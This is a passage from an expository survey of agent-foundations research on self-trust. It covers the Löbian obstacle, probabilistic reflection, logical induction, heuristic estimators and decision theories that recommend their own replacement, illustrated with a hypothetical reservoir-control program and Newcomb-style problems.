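The obvious rule is to accept a program Y when PA proves that Y is a winner. A program with this rule is a winner if PA is sound, but the Löbian obstacle prevents it from accepting itself. To accept itself, it would need PA to prove, for every Y, "if PA proves that Y is a winner, then Y is a winner". For a Y that always refuses chocolate, this amounts to saying that PA is consistent.

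Under a weaker criterion, X accepts Y when PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, since the sentence is trivial when Y is X, but it also accepts every other program. Call the sentence C, and suppose PA proves it. Then X accepts Y. If X is a winner, it accepts only winners, so Y is a winner too, and C is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if C is provable, then C". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves C, whatever Y is. X is a loser because it accepts even programs that refuse chocolate.

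The forum post repairs the rule by counting the steps in which a program can lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y when PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X can. X accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, no program X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps. Then no program X accepts can lose in two steps, and the same argument repeats for every number of steps. X is therefore a winner, and it accepts itself and every program PA proves to be a winner.

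Counting steps also blocks the argument that defeated the previous rule. If X accepts Y and X can't lose in ten steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in nine. Using Löb's theorem would require a proof in PA that if X can't lose in ten steps, neither can Y, but the guarantee for Y is always one step shorter.

James Payor, in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), changes what X has to prove about a successor. He calls a program good, in a new sense, if it says yes to chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good in the same sense. X accepts Y when there is a proof that Y is good. Write G(Y) for "Y is good" and □ for "is provable". To accept itself, X needs a proof that for every Y,

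□G(Y) → □G(Y).

This is trivially true, so X accepts itself. The obvious rule required □G(Y) → G(Y), with the original meaning of "good", and Löb's theorem blocked this. According to Payor, the problem is that under the obvious rule, one proof of fixed length has to guarantee that later proofs of every length are sound. With the new rule, X only has to show that each later successor will have its own proof.

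The new rule accepts every program that the obvious rule accepts, and it also accepts the program that uses the obvious rule. It doesn't accept a program that requires only a proof that a proof exists, although such a program is just as safe if the theory is sound. To accept one, X would need □□G(Y) → □G(Y), which is again too strong a claim about programs that refuse chocolate. Payor calls his method brittle and says it still doesn't let a program trust its own theory.

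A program that is good in the new sense is also not guaranteed to say yes to chocolate at every step in a chain of approvals. Suppose X accepts Y, and Y accepts Z. X's goodness gives a proof that Y is good, but only someone who trusts the proof can conclude that Y really is good and go on to Z. Payor needs the theory to be sound for this step. X can approve its copy without assuming soundness because it approves the copy for having the right proofs, but the designers must still explain why proofs of this kind keep the valley dry.

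The same method fails with the button. Suppose a program is good if it presses the button or hands over to a program that is provably good. A program that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself is then good exactly if it is provably good. If G is the statement that this program is good, the theory proves □G → G, and by Löb's theorem it proves G. The program is therefore provably good even though it puts off pressing the button forever.

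A refusal of chocolate happens at a specific link in the chain, but a failure ever to press the button does not, so the designers have to add a deadline. They can define a program as meeting a deadline of n steps if it presses the button now or hands over to a program that provably meets a deadline of n − 1, with no program meeting a deadline of zero. There is then no proof in a sound theory that the procrastinator meets any deadline.

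All of these repairs keep proof as the standard and change the theory, the statement to prove or the range of permitted successors. Armstrong suggested a larger change, as Demski and colleagues recount. He observed that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would keep their properties when they rewrite themselves.

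## Self-trust in agents that reason with probabilities

An agent that reasons with probabilities can trust its successor without assuming that all of the successor's conclusions are true. It can trust the successor as people trust a good weather forecaster, expecting about nine in ten of the events she calls 90% likely to happen. Philosophers had already studied this kind of trust in one's own later self and found cases where it goes wrong.

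### Deferring to one's own later opinion

Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should treat their later selves as experts. Under his reflection principle, a person's credence in A, supposing that her later credence in A will be x, is also x:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

Her present credence therefore equals her expected later credence. Briggs states the principle roughly this way in *Distorted Reflection*. The forecaster who has not yet looked at the radar satisfies it, because she thinks her later credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, and the average of these is her present 0.7.

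The averages can match even when she doesn't trust her later credence. Suppose she suspects that someone has wired the radar backwards, so that it rains on half the days when the radar moves her credence to 0.9 and on 90% of the days when the radar moves it to 0.5. Her expected later credence is still 0.7, but she would be foolish to act on the credence the radar gives her. A program deciding whether to hand over control to a successor therefore needs the conditional formula.

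Van Fraassen first defended the principle with a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets at different times that each look fair when a person makes them but together guarantee her a loss. Suppose an operator has just seen that a spillway gate is shut, and knows that in a year she will have forgotten and will give it a probability of 0.5. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 95 cents that pays $1 if the gate was shut today, and in a year he buys it back for 50 cents. She loses 45 cents either way. But to follow the principle, she would have to lower her credence to 0.5 today and ignore what she has just seen. Cases like this show why *Reflections on Reflection* (1994) calls the principle counterintuitive.

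Drugs cause the same trouble. If the operator knows that tonight's medicine will leave her certain that the dam can't overflow, the principle requires her to be certain of it now. Van Fraassen (1995) replied by comparing most of the critics' examples to Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens. He also stopped relying on Dutch book arguments. Briggs points out that the same kind of argument supports conditionalization, the standard rule for changing credences in response to evidence. Giving up Dutch book arguments therefore weakens the case for that rule too.

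One way to avoid this problem is to limit the reflection principle to learning and other favourable changes, as Spohn (2023) does in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*. Spohn adds a separate, backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable changes. On this view, the operator should defer to the opinion she will have after reading tomorrow's gauges, but not to the one she will have after taking the medicine.

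So the reservoir program must determine whether a rewrite counts as learning before it can defer to the result. Running the old checker for longer usually counts as learning, if nothing corrupts its memory. A checker with different rules might count as learning, like the gauges, or might not, like the medicine, and the reflection principle doesn't help determine which.

### Where the proof of Löb's theorem breaks

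This kind of deference would be useless to a program if it led to the same absurdities as trust in proofs. In the 2013 forum post *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, Stuart Armstrong replaced provability with high probability in the proof of Löb's theorem and found that the proof then fails.

If the threshold for belief is 0.9, the self-referential sentence L becomes "if P(L) ≥ 0.9, then A". The fourth line of the original proof is that if L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable. The corresponding line here would be that if P(L) ≥ 0.9, the agent is confident that P(L) ≥ 0.9. But an agent of the kind Armstrong considered knows its own probabilities only to within a small margin. It can be confident that P(L) ≥ 0.89, or 0.899, but not that P(L) ≥ 0.9, which the next step of the proof requires.

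Even if the agent knew its own probabilities exactly, the errors would add up. Suppose it gives 0.9 to "if P(L) ≥ 0.9, then A" and 0.99 to "P(L) ≥ 0.9". Together, these guarantee only that A has a probability of at least 0.89, because the two chances of error could add. The theorem's assumption, "if P(A) ≥ 0.9, then A", can't be applied at 0.89, so the proof can't continue.

Taking A to be "0 = 1" also gives a direct counterexample. Any reasonable agent gives "0 = 1" a probability of 0 and can see that this is less than 0.9. It is therefore certain of the sentence "if P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the conditional's first half is false, and it doesn't have to accept that 0 = 1. A consistent theory T can't do the same with provability, because it can't prove that "0 = 1" has no proof in T.

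### A probability function that describes itself

Armstrong's argument depends on an agent that can reason about its own probabilities without contradiction. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz had described one earlier in 2013. They faced a difficulty that goes back to Alfred Tarski, who showed that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of that language. If one did, some sentence would be equivalent to its own negation.

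An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly faces a similar paradox. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.3". If P(G) is less than 0.3, the agent knows that G is true, so P(G) should be 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 0.3 or more, the agent knows that G is false, so P(G) should be 0, which is also a contradiction.

Christiano and his co-authors therefore allowed a small margin of error. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

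if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent can now give G a probability of exactly 0.3. It is certain that P(G) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it can never tell whether P(G) is below 0.3 or equal to it. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* explains that this value contradicts G only slightly, and that the agent can't see its own probabilities precisely enough to react. It has been proved that any consistent theory has a probability function that satisfies the condition and gives all the theory's theorems a probability of 1.

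*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers adding the principle "whatever S proves has probability 1" to a theory S itself. This principle resembles the soundness principle that Löb's theorem rules out, but it is weaker because probability 1 doesn't entail truth. The paper therefore raises the hope that it is compatible with Gödel's theorems.

An agent must also be able to compute its probabilities. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post that announced the 2013 result, Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone gave a computable version and worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it. A reader objected in the comments that nobody had shown the probability function to be definable in the language it was about. He thought the reflection principle would have little force without that.

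In 2014, Fallenstein showed that this logic has a more practical problem, because it again allows an agent that never presses the button. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* derives a similar failure for agents that consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that gives the probabilities of what programs will do, including programs that consult it. Each version of the agent presses the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later version will press it. Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 that version 5 or a later one presses. It would also have to give a probability below 1 that version 6 or a later one presses, so version 5 would press, and the first probability should have been 1. The oracle must therefore give a probability of 1 at every step that a later version will press, which means that the versions can all wait and the button may never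 be pressed.

The ordinary rules of probability allow this mistake. A function can give probability 1 to "some version presses the button" and 0 to "version n presses it" for every n, because the rules don't exclude the nonstandard numbers that also caused problems for infinite sequences of theories. In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that excludes them by requiring the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. But a function that satisfies this condition and gets simple calculations right gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to prove that no such function is definable in arithmetic, so no program can compute one or approach one in the limit. A designer who wants computable probabilities has to prevent endless delay another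 way, such as by setting a deadline.

### Prices for logical sentences

Three years after the probabilistic logic, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a computable way to assign a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revise the probabilities day by day. A reasoner with limited time can't follow ordinary probability theory, which requires every consequence of an axiom to be at least as probable as the axiom, even before the reasoner has derived it.

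Logical induction treats a probability as a price. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.5 means that anyone can buy or sell shares in φ for 50 cents. Each day, a theorem prover for some theory publishes more theorems, which gradually determine what the shares are worth. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, calls this theory "trusted", and the trust comes from whoever chose the theory.

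A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day in response to the prices. Its running time can grow only polynomially with the number of days, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no trader can exploit.

Suppose the reservoir program considers one new valve routine a day and needs to predict whether it would pass a simulation that takes weeks to run. The result follows logically from the routine's code and the flood data. Suppose also that 90% of the routines pass, but nobody can quickly tell which. If the price stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share in each routine and gain an average of 40 cents per share. A logical inductor's prices therefore have to settle near 90 cents, so it gives new routines about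 a 90% probability of passing weeks before their simulations finish. If there were a quick sign of which routines pass, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to reflect it too.

To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues first consider a single trader. Because its orders change continuously with the prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that prices exist at which it cannot gain from trading. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, or less than $1 in total. It then combines a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader and sets prices against that one. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so none of them can.

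The resulting probabilities handle several of the earlier difficulties:

- For any computable function f, the inductor's probability on day n that its theory has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1, if the theory is consistent. Its probability that the theory is consistent without any limit on length stays strictly between 0 and 1.
- For sentences such as "on day n, this sentence has a probability below 0.8", the inductor's probabilities approach 0.8. The continuity of the traders does the work of the margin of error in the 2013 logic.
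- If a series of programs never halt, the inductor's probability that the nth one halts within f(n) steps approaches 0, even if no proof shows that it never halts.

The last of these is relevant to the button. If no version will ever press it, a program that searches for the first press never halts. A logical inductor would learn to expect no press before any computable deadline, although it might never rule out a press at some point. This supports using deadlines as a remedy.

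### What the self-trust theorem guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove two results that correspond to the two forms of van Fraassen's principle. By the first, the inductor's probability for a sentence approaches its expectation of the probability it will have on a later day. The second corresponds to the conditional formula, and they call it self-trust. Let f(n) be a day after day n, φₙ the sentence under consideration on day n, and pₙ a threshold. Let Iₙ be 1 if the probability of φₙ on day f(n) will be clearly above pₙ, 0 if it won't be above pₙ, and something in between if it will be only just above. Then

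Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Iₙ] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Iₙ].

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows".

Suppose φₙ is the sentence that a certain valve routine passes its simulation, and the inductor gives φₙ a probability of only 0.3 today. It also gives a 0.2 probability that by day f(n) it will be more than 95% sure of φₙ. By the theorem, its probability that it will later be this confident and that the routine passes is at least about 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. So if it learned today only that it would later be more than 95% sure of φₙ, it would raise its probability for φₙ from 0.3 to at least about 0.95.

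The reason is that a trader could profit from any lower value. Suppose a share in "the routine passes, and the later price is above 95 cents" costs 15 cents today. The trader buys one and sells 0.95 of a share in "the later price is above 95 cents" for 19 cents, which leaves it 4 cents ahead. If the later price is 95 cents or lower, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 4 cents. If it is higher, the trader can sell the first share for more than 95 cents and pay the 95 cents it owes on the second. It gains at least 4 cents either way, and it can repeat the trade with other routines.

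Because the transition in Iₙ is gradual, the theorem lets the inductor disagree with its later self about paradoxical sentences, much as the operator may disagree with herself after the medicine. Suppose φₙ is "on day f(n), this sentence will have a probability below 0.5". If its later probability is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so the inductor shouldn't adopt that probability.

The inductor thus has a kind of self-trust that no consistent theory can get by proof, and it has this without proving that its theory is consistent. But the approximation is guaranteed to improve only eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their bounds on how long this takes are poor and that the algorithm is impractical. On any particular day, the inductor could trust its later self far too little or too much, even when an important decision depends on it.

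The theorem also does not cover most rewrites. It compares the inductor's prices today with the prices that the same algorithm will set later, after more proofs and calculation. Because the algorithm keeps what it has learned, its later prices always count as the result of learning in van Fraassen's restricted sense. The reservoir's new checker is a different algorithm, so the theorem does not apply to it. An inductor can still learn from the checker, since a trader that bets on its verdicts will make money if they are usually right, and prices will then move towards those verdicts. But this requires a long record of verdicts that the theorem prover eventually confirms or refutes, and the checker would still only influence the prices, not set them.

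### From trusting beliefs to trusting choices

A logical inductor supplies only probabilities, so an agent also needs a rule for turning them into actions. In 2018, contributors to online forums on AI alignment tried to show that an agent that maximises expected utility according to an inductor's estimates would keep choosing successors like itself. The first result showed only that such an agent learns not to prefer another program's actions to its own for a fixed number of steps, and only if it can calculate the other program's actions in advance. This excludes any program that responds to its surroundings, as a valve program must.

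The number of steps is limited because small doubts accumulate. Suppose the reservoir program plans to lower the water a little every day for 100 days before the flood season, and the plan is worthless unless it finishes. If the program is 99% sure on each day that it will continue, its probability of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the program may reasonably decide not to start. With an inductor, the daily doubts shrink over time, but as plans get longer, they may not shrink fast enough to make finishing likely.

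Forgetting is a problem here as well. A later version that has deleted its record of past actions may assume that it did what it usually does. If it spent a month running some other program instead, the present version can foresee how the later version's estimates will be wrong, and shouldn't defer to them.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* avoids some of these difficulties by looking only one step ahead. Its argument relies on the agent calculating what a rival program would do next, so that it can copy the action without installing the program. The argument doesn't apply to a successor that is valuable because it makes choices the agent can't calculate.

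The argument also assumes that the agent trusts its next version's expectations on the supposition that it will take a particular action. The post's author calls this assumption "emphatically false in general". He at first thought it extremely plausible for supposed facts that the next version is certain to know, but became less confident after a discussion in the comments. The proof also uses exact equalities, which a logical inductor reaches only in the limit.

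Rare actions cause a further conflict. An inductor's estimates are good for actions it takes often but can be nonsense for those it almost never takes, and rewriting its own code is probably a rare action. The usual remedy is to try every action occasionally at random. But the proof assumes that the agent's successor always chooses the best action, so it fails if the successor sometimes acts at random.

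### Estimates that can't predict their own errors

A logical inductor learns to trust a method from the method's track record. Another research programme tries to base trust on the content of arguments, even when they fall short of proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. If the arguments give no reason to think that two events are related, the estimator treats them as independent and multiplies their probabilities.

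Christiano, Neyman and Xu illustrate the presumption of independence with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so the presumption gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that x and x + 2 are both prime, which suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but this has to be corrected because one of the two numbers is always even. Unlike a proof checker, an estimator has to revise its estimates when given such facts. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have, including respect for proofs, and know of no estimator that has them all.

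Self-trust entered the programme as a further requirement. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, argue that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for its estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. They require that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

This is the average form of van Fraassen's principle, with arguments in place of evidence. In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the numbers from 101 to 120. With no arguments, the estimate should be 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true value, 78. Before the first proof, the expected value of the next estimate should be 90, because if it were 90.5,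 the current estimate should already be 90.5.

A second requirement, similar to the conditional form, is that the estimator's error about Y should have no predictable relation to any estimate it makes of another quantity from the same arguments or fewer. The forecaster with the reversed radar would fail this requirement because her errors go up and down with her forecasts.

An estimator might satisfy the equation even if its later estimates were no good. When asked to predict its own later estimate, it could detect such questions and return its present estimate. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues want self-trust to follow from the way the estimator handles every question, and they leave open whether the other requirements would rule out this trick.

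They also tried replacing the requirement with one that outsiders can measure. Under the new requirement, the estimator's errors must average zero over many similar problems and show no relation to certain simple predictors. For one family of problems, they proved that finding even the best estimator of a simple linear kind is too hard for any algorithm that computer scientists expect to exist. For another, the permanent of a matrix (a sum of products of its entries), they found an estimator that meets the new requirement, but it sometimes gives a negative answer when every entry is positive, which means the permanent must be positive too. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed, and the search for a heuristic estimator with justified self-trust was still open in October 2024.

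## Decision theories that recommend their own replacement

Even an agent with accurate probabilities needs a rule for choosing between actions. Philosophers disagree about what the rule should be. Under either of the two rules they discuss most, an agent that can rewrite itself will sometimes conclude that it should follow a different rule.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left that box empty otherwise. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives a version in which the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases.

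Evidential decision theory rates an action by how well the agent would expect things to go if it learned it was going to take that action. Taking one box is strong evidence that the opaque box holds the million, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so its expected value is $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, and an evidential agent therefore takes one box.

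Causal decision theory rates an action by its expected effects. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a common way to formalize this, in which the agent draws a graph of what causes what, cuts the links between its action and the action's causes, and works out what follows from each choice. Nothing the agent does can change the contents of the opaque box. If p is the probability that the box contains the million, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000. A causal agent therefore takes both, whatever p is.

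Agents that take one box usually leave with $1 million, and agents that take both usually leave with $1,000. Causal theorists accept this, but reply that an agent that found the opaque box empty could never have had the million, and would have left with nothing if it had taken only that box.

### Rewriting before the prediction

Suppose a causal agent learns in the morning that a predictor will read its code at noon, fill the boxes, and offer them in the evening. Assume for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. If the agent leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes, the predictor will foresee this, and the agent will get $1,000. If it installs a rule to take only the opaque box, the predictor will read the rule and the agent will get $1,000,000. The rewrite comes before the prediction and influences it, so by causal standards the agent should install the rule.

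The rewrite also has to last. Once the boxes are full, causal reasoning again favours taking both, so a successor that still reasoned this way would change back in the evening, and the predictor would foresee that too. The agent needs a successor that keeps the rule even when dropping it would gain $1,000.

If the predictor had read the code at eight, the agent would instead reject a rule to take one box at nine, because nothing it did by then could affect the opaque box and the rule would cost it $1,000.

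A causal agent therefore prefers a successor that one-boxes only when the prediction is made later. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, titled after the successor's nickname, describes it as taking one box if the predictor examined the successor and both boxes if the predictor examined the original agent. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns $999,000 more than two-boxing. Soares and Fallenstein state the general result that, at any time t, causal decision theory recommends following from then on whatever rule has the best expected effects as calculated at t. Such a rule does well in problems of this kind that begin after t and badly in those that began earlier.

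Copies of a program create the same difficulty. Suppose the engineers plan to install a copy of the reservoir program at a neighbouring dam. Each program will then decide, without communicating, whether to share the river's spare capacity or take all of it. If both share, each gets 2. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. The programs are deterministic and receive the same inputs, so they will choose alike. Before the copying, a causal program rewrites itself to share, because the copy will inherit the change and the program will get 2 instead of 1. If it considers the rewrite only after the copying, it has no reason to make it, since its own rewrite wouldn't cause the other program to change, so neither program shares and each gets 1.

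Anyone who has the original code can exploit this weakness. In a case Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, a researcher obtains the original source code of a wealthy trading program. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. After he gets the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the program can rewrite itself to refuse.

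A program that would take this chance to rewrite itself is safe, because the researcher can predict the rewrite from the original code. But a causal program reasons that his prediction depends on the old code, which it can no longer affect. If he releases the virus, paying costs $50 million less than refusing. If the program is certain that the version he examines would avoid the rewrite, it will pay up to $49 million to avoid rewriting itself.

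A causal agent might take one box without any rewrite if the predictor works by simulating it. The agent then can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one, and if it is the simulated one, its choice determines whether the predictor fills the box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses this idea. If the agent thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, taking one box gains an average of $500,000 and costs an average of $500. This argument works only if the simulated agent wants the real one to have the money, and it fails if the predictor uses some other method, such as a short proof about the agent's code.

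Evidential agents have reasons to rewrite themselves too. In another example from Soares and Fallenstein, a trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is coming and predicts perfectly how the program would respond to a request for $100 million. She sends the request only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't. An evidential program that receives the request pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Programs that pay lose $100.2 million on average, while programs that refuse lose only $0.6 million. Before the researcher examines it, an evidential program would choose to become one that refuses.

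### The argument against a self-replacing theory

Many people in agent foundations take these cases to show that both theories are wrong. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it has no reason to switch to another. The argument that a correct theory must have this property has three premises:

1. There is a problem in which theory T recommends that the agent replace T with a different procedure.
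2. The problem is fair, meaning that the outcome depends on what agents choose and not on how they arrive at their choices.
3. The correct theory of rational choice would not recommend its own replacement in a fair problem.

If all three hold, T is not the correct theory.

The version of Newcomb's problem with a rewrite at nine o'clock supports the first premise. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defends the third by saying we would expect the correct theory "to endorse its own use". If it didn't, reading a decision theory textbook might make someone's life worse, and their loved ones might have to hide such books from them. Demski and colleagues likewise consider a theory inconsistent in some sense if it recommends switching to another, though they call this kind of consistency a rather strict condition on rationality.

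In the evening, causal decision theory still rates taking both boxes as the right choice. It recommends a different successor because of the effects of having that successor, much as a truthful magazine could report that its readers would be happier if they didn't read it. The theory is therefore not inconsistent in the way Elga's magazine would be if it recommended a rival's ratings.

### Parfit's reply

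Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives us reason to reject the third premise. He defends a different theory, the Self-interest Theory, against the same kind of attack. On this theory, a rational person does whatever will be best for himself. In an example based on Thomas Schelling's work, an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The robber will probably kill the whole family whether or not the man obeys. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Threats and torture no longer affect him, so the robber can only flee.

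Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, but the man's actions under its influence are irrational. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. It shows that a theory can be true even if it recommends becoming disposed to act against it. The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* applies his arguments to Newcomb's problem. On this view, the causal agent is right to turn itself into a one-boxer in the morning, but its successor acts irrationally in the evening by leaving $1,000 behind.

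David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that if a disposition is in someone's interest to have, acting on that disposition is rational. Parfit (2001) replies in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with a story about two people on a desert island who can see each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb, so the other makes himself into someone who ignores threats. The first then has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. It was rational for the second to become someone who ignores threats, but it is hard to believe that it is rational for him to ignore this one and die over a coconut.

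Gauthier revised his principle so that it applies only if people still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their lives go better. Parfit replies that the man's disposition might once have saved his life, in which case the revised principle still requires him to die over the coconut. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be beneficial at the time of acting. This would solve the coconut case, but Parfit points out that it would weaken Gauthier's case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement but may only be a disadvantage when the time comes to keep it, and the same is true of the one-boxer's disposition in the evening.

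Parfit also reports an objection from Shelly Kagan to using the old theory's advice as evidence for the new one. If the old theory is true, any theory that contradicts it is false, and if the old theory is false, its advice doesn't matter. So even if causal agents would all choose the same successor, their choice wouldn't show that the successor follows the correct theory.

In the later version of Parfit's example, the robber sees the man take the drug, so the crazy acts that follow do no good. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor fills the box because it foresees the act that Parfit's defenders call irrational. A causal theorist can reply that this act has no good effects either, because the box has already been filled. The disagreement is then about whether an act can have anything in its favour besides its effects, and the possibility of rewriting a decision procedure doesn't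 settle that.

Engineers may want a reflectively consistent procedure even if Parfit is right. Proofs about a program that uses causal decision theory may stop being true once the program replaces its decision procedure. Proofs about a program that has no reason to replace its procedure are more likely to stay relevant, whichever theory of rationality is correct.

### Environments that punish a way of thinking

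The second premise excludes cases like one in the forum post *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*. A mother offers to pay for lunch if her child, who can rewrite his own mind, makes himself so disgusted by eating animals that he becomes a vegetarian. She can tell whether he has really changed, so he can't get the free lunch just by ordering a salad.

An offer of this kind can make any theory recommend its own replacement. If someone pays a million dollars to every agent that deletes theory T, an agent that follows T will delete it, and this is no evidence against T. Demski and colleagues therefore require that success depend only on how rational the agent is. An environment can fairly punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk in another direction, but not for running on a particular kind of processor or being written in C++ instead of Python. Alice would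 also be unfair by this standard, because she treated an AI well or badly based on its utility function.

People disagree about whether Newcomb's problem is fair. The fact that the predictor rewards every agent it expects to take one box, however the agent reaches that decision, suggests that the problem is fair. But a causal theorist can object that the predictor is rewarding a disposition the agent had earlier, since nothing the agent does in the evening will put money in an empty box. The problem is fair if we are comparing policies for the whole day, but not if we are comparing only the actions still open in the evening.

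### Paying Omega after losing the toss

An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates policies from the beginning. Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009, and Demski and colleagues introduce it with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

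Causal and evidential agents refuse, because once they know the result, paying only loses them $10. Before the toss, however, they would have preferred to commit themselves to paying. A policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Either agent would rewrite itself in advance if it could.

An updateless agent pays. It takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. In the first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, the agent responds to an observation o with the action a that maximises

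E[u | my response to o is a].

Here u is utility, and E is an average over the agent's prior, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. The agent uses the observation o to look up which response it has to choose, but not to rule out possibilities. Tails therefore keeps its weight of one half in the average, even after the agent observes heads.

Engineers who already know that the coin landed heads would prefer a program that keeps the $10, especially if Omega came back every week to ask for another $10 because of the same toss. A program whose prior gives weight to possibilities that its designers have already ruled out may spend their money on those possibilities. Designers can reduce the cost by building what they know into the prior, but then they have to decide when the program should stop learning in the ordinary way.

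An updateless agent does learn from evidence when doing so is useful. Demski and colleagues describe a variant in which the coin has an unknown bias and Omega first shows the agent some trial tosses. If, on tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after these particular trials, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. But if Omega averages over all the trials that the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and always pay.

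### Choosing one response or a whole policy

An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so its choices can be badly coordinated. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

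Pressing green twice is clearly best. But "first round" and "second round" are different observations, so UDT 1.0 chooses the two responses separately. If the agent believes it will press red in the other round with probability r, whatever it does in this one, then red is worth 5r dollars and green is worth 10(1 − r). Red looks better whenever r is above 2/3. An agent that expects itself to press red can therefore keep pressing red. (If the two rounds looked identical, there would be only one response to choose, and the agent would choose green.)

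Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the complete policy π that maximises

E[u | my policy is π].

This compares "green both times" directly with "red both times", so the agent presses green.

### A short proof for UDT 1.1

Having a good policy doesn't by itself show that an agent would leave its code alone. In 2024, Demski wrote in *In defense of open-minded UDT* that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport offered several such theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

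One definition of trust treats an agent at each moment of decision as a separate party. One party, the trustor, can modify another, the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if it doesn't prefer to make any of a particular set of possible modifications. The two can be earlier and later stages of one agent, but the definition also covers people deciding whether to change an AI system, and an AI system that could interfere with people.

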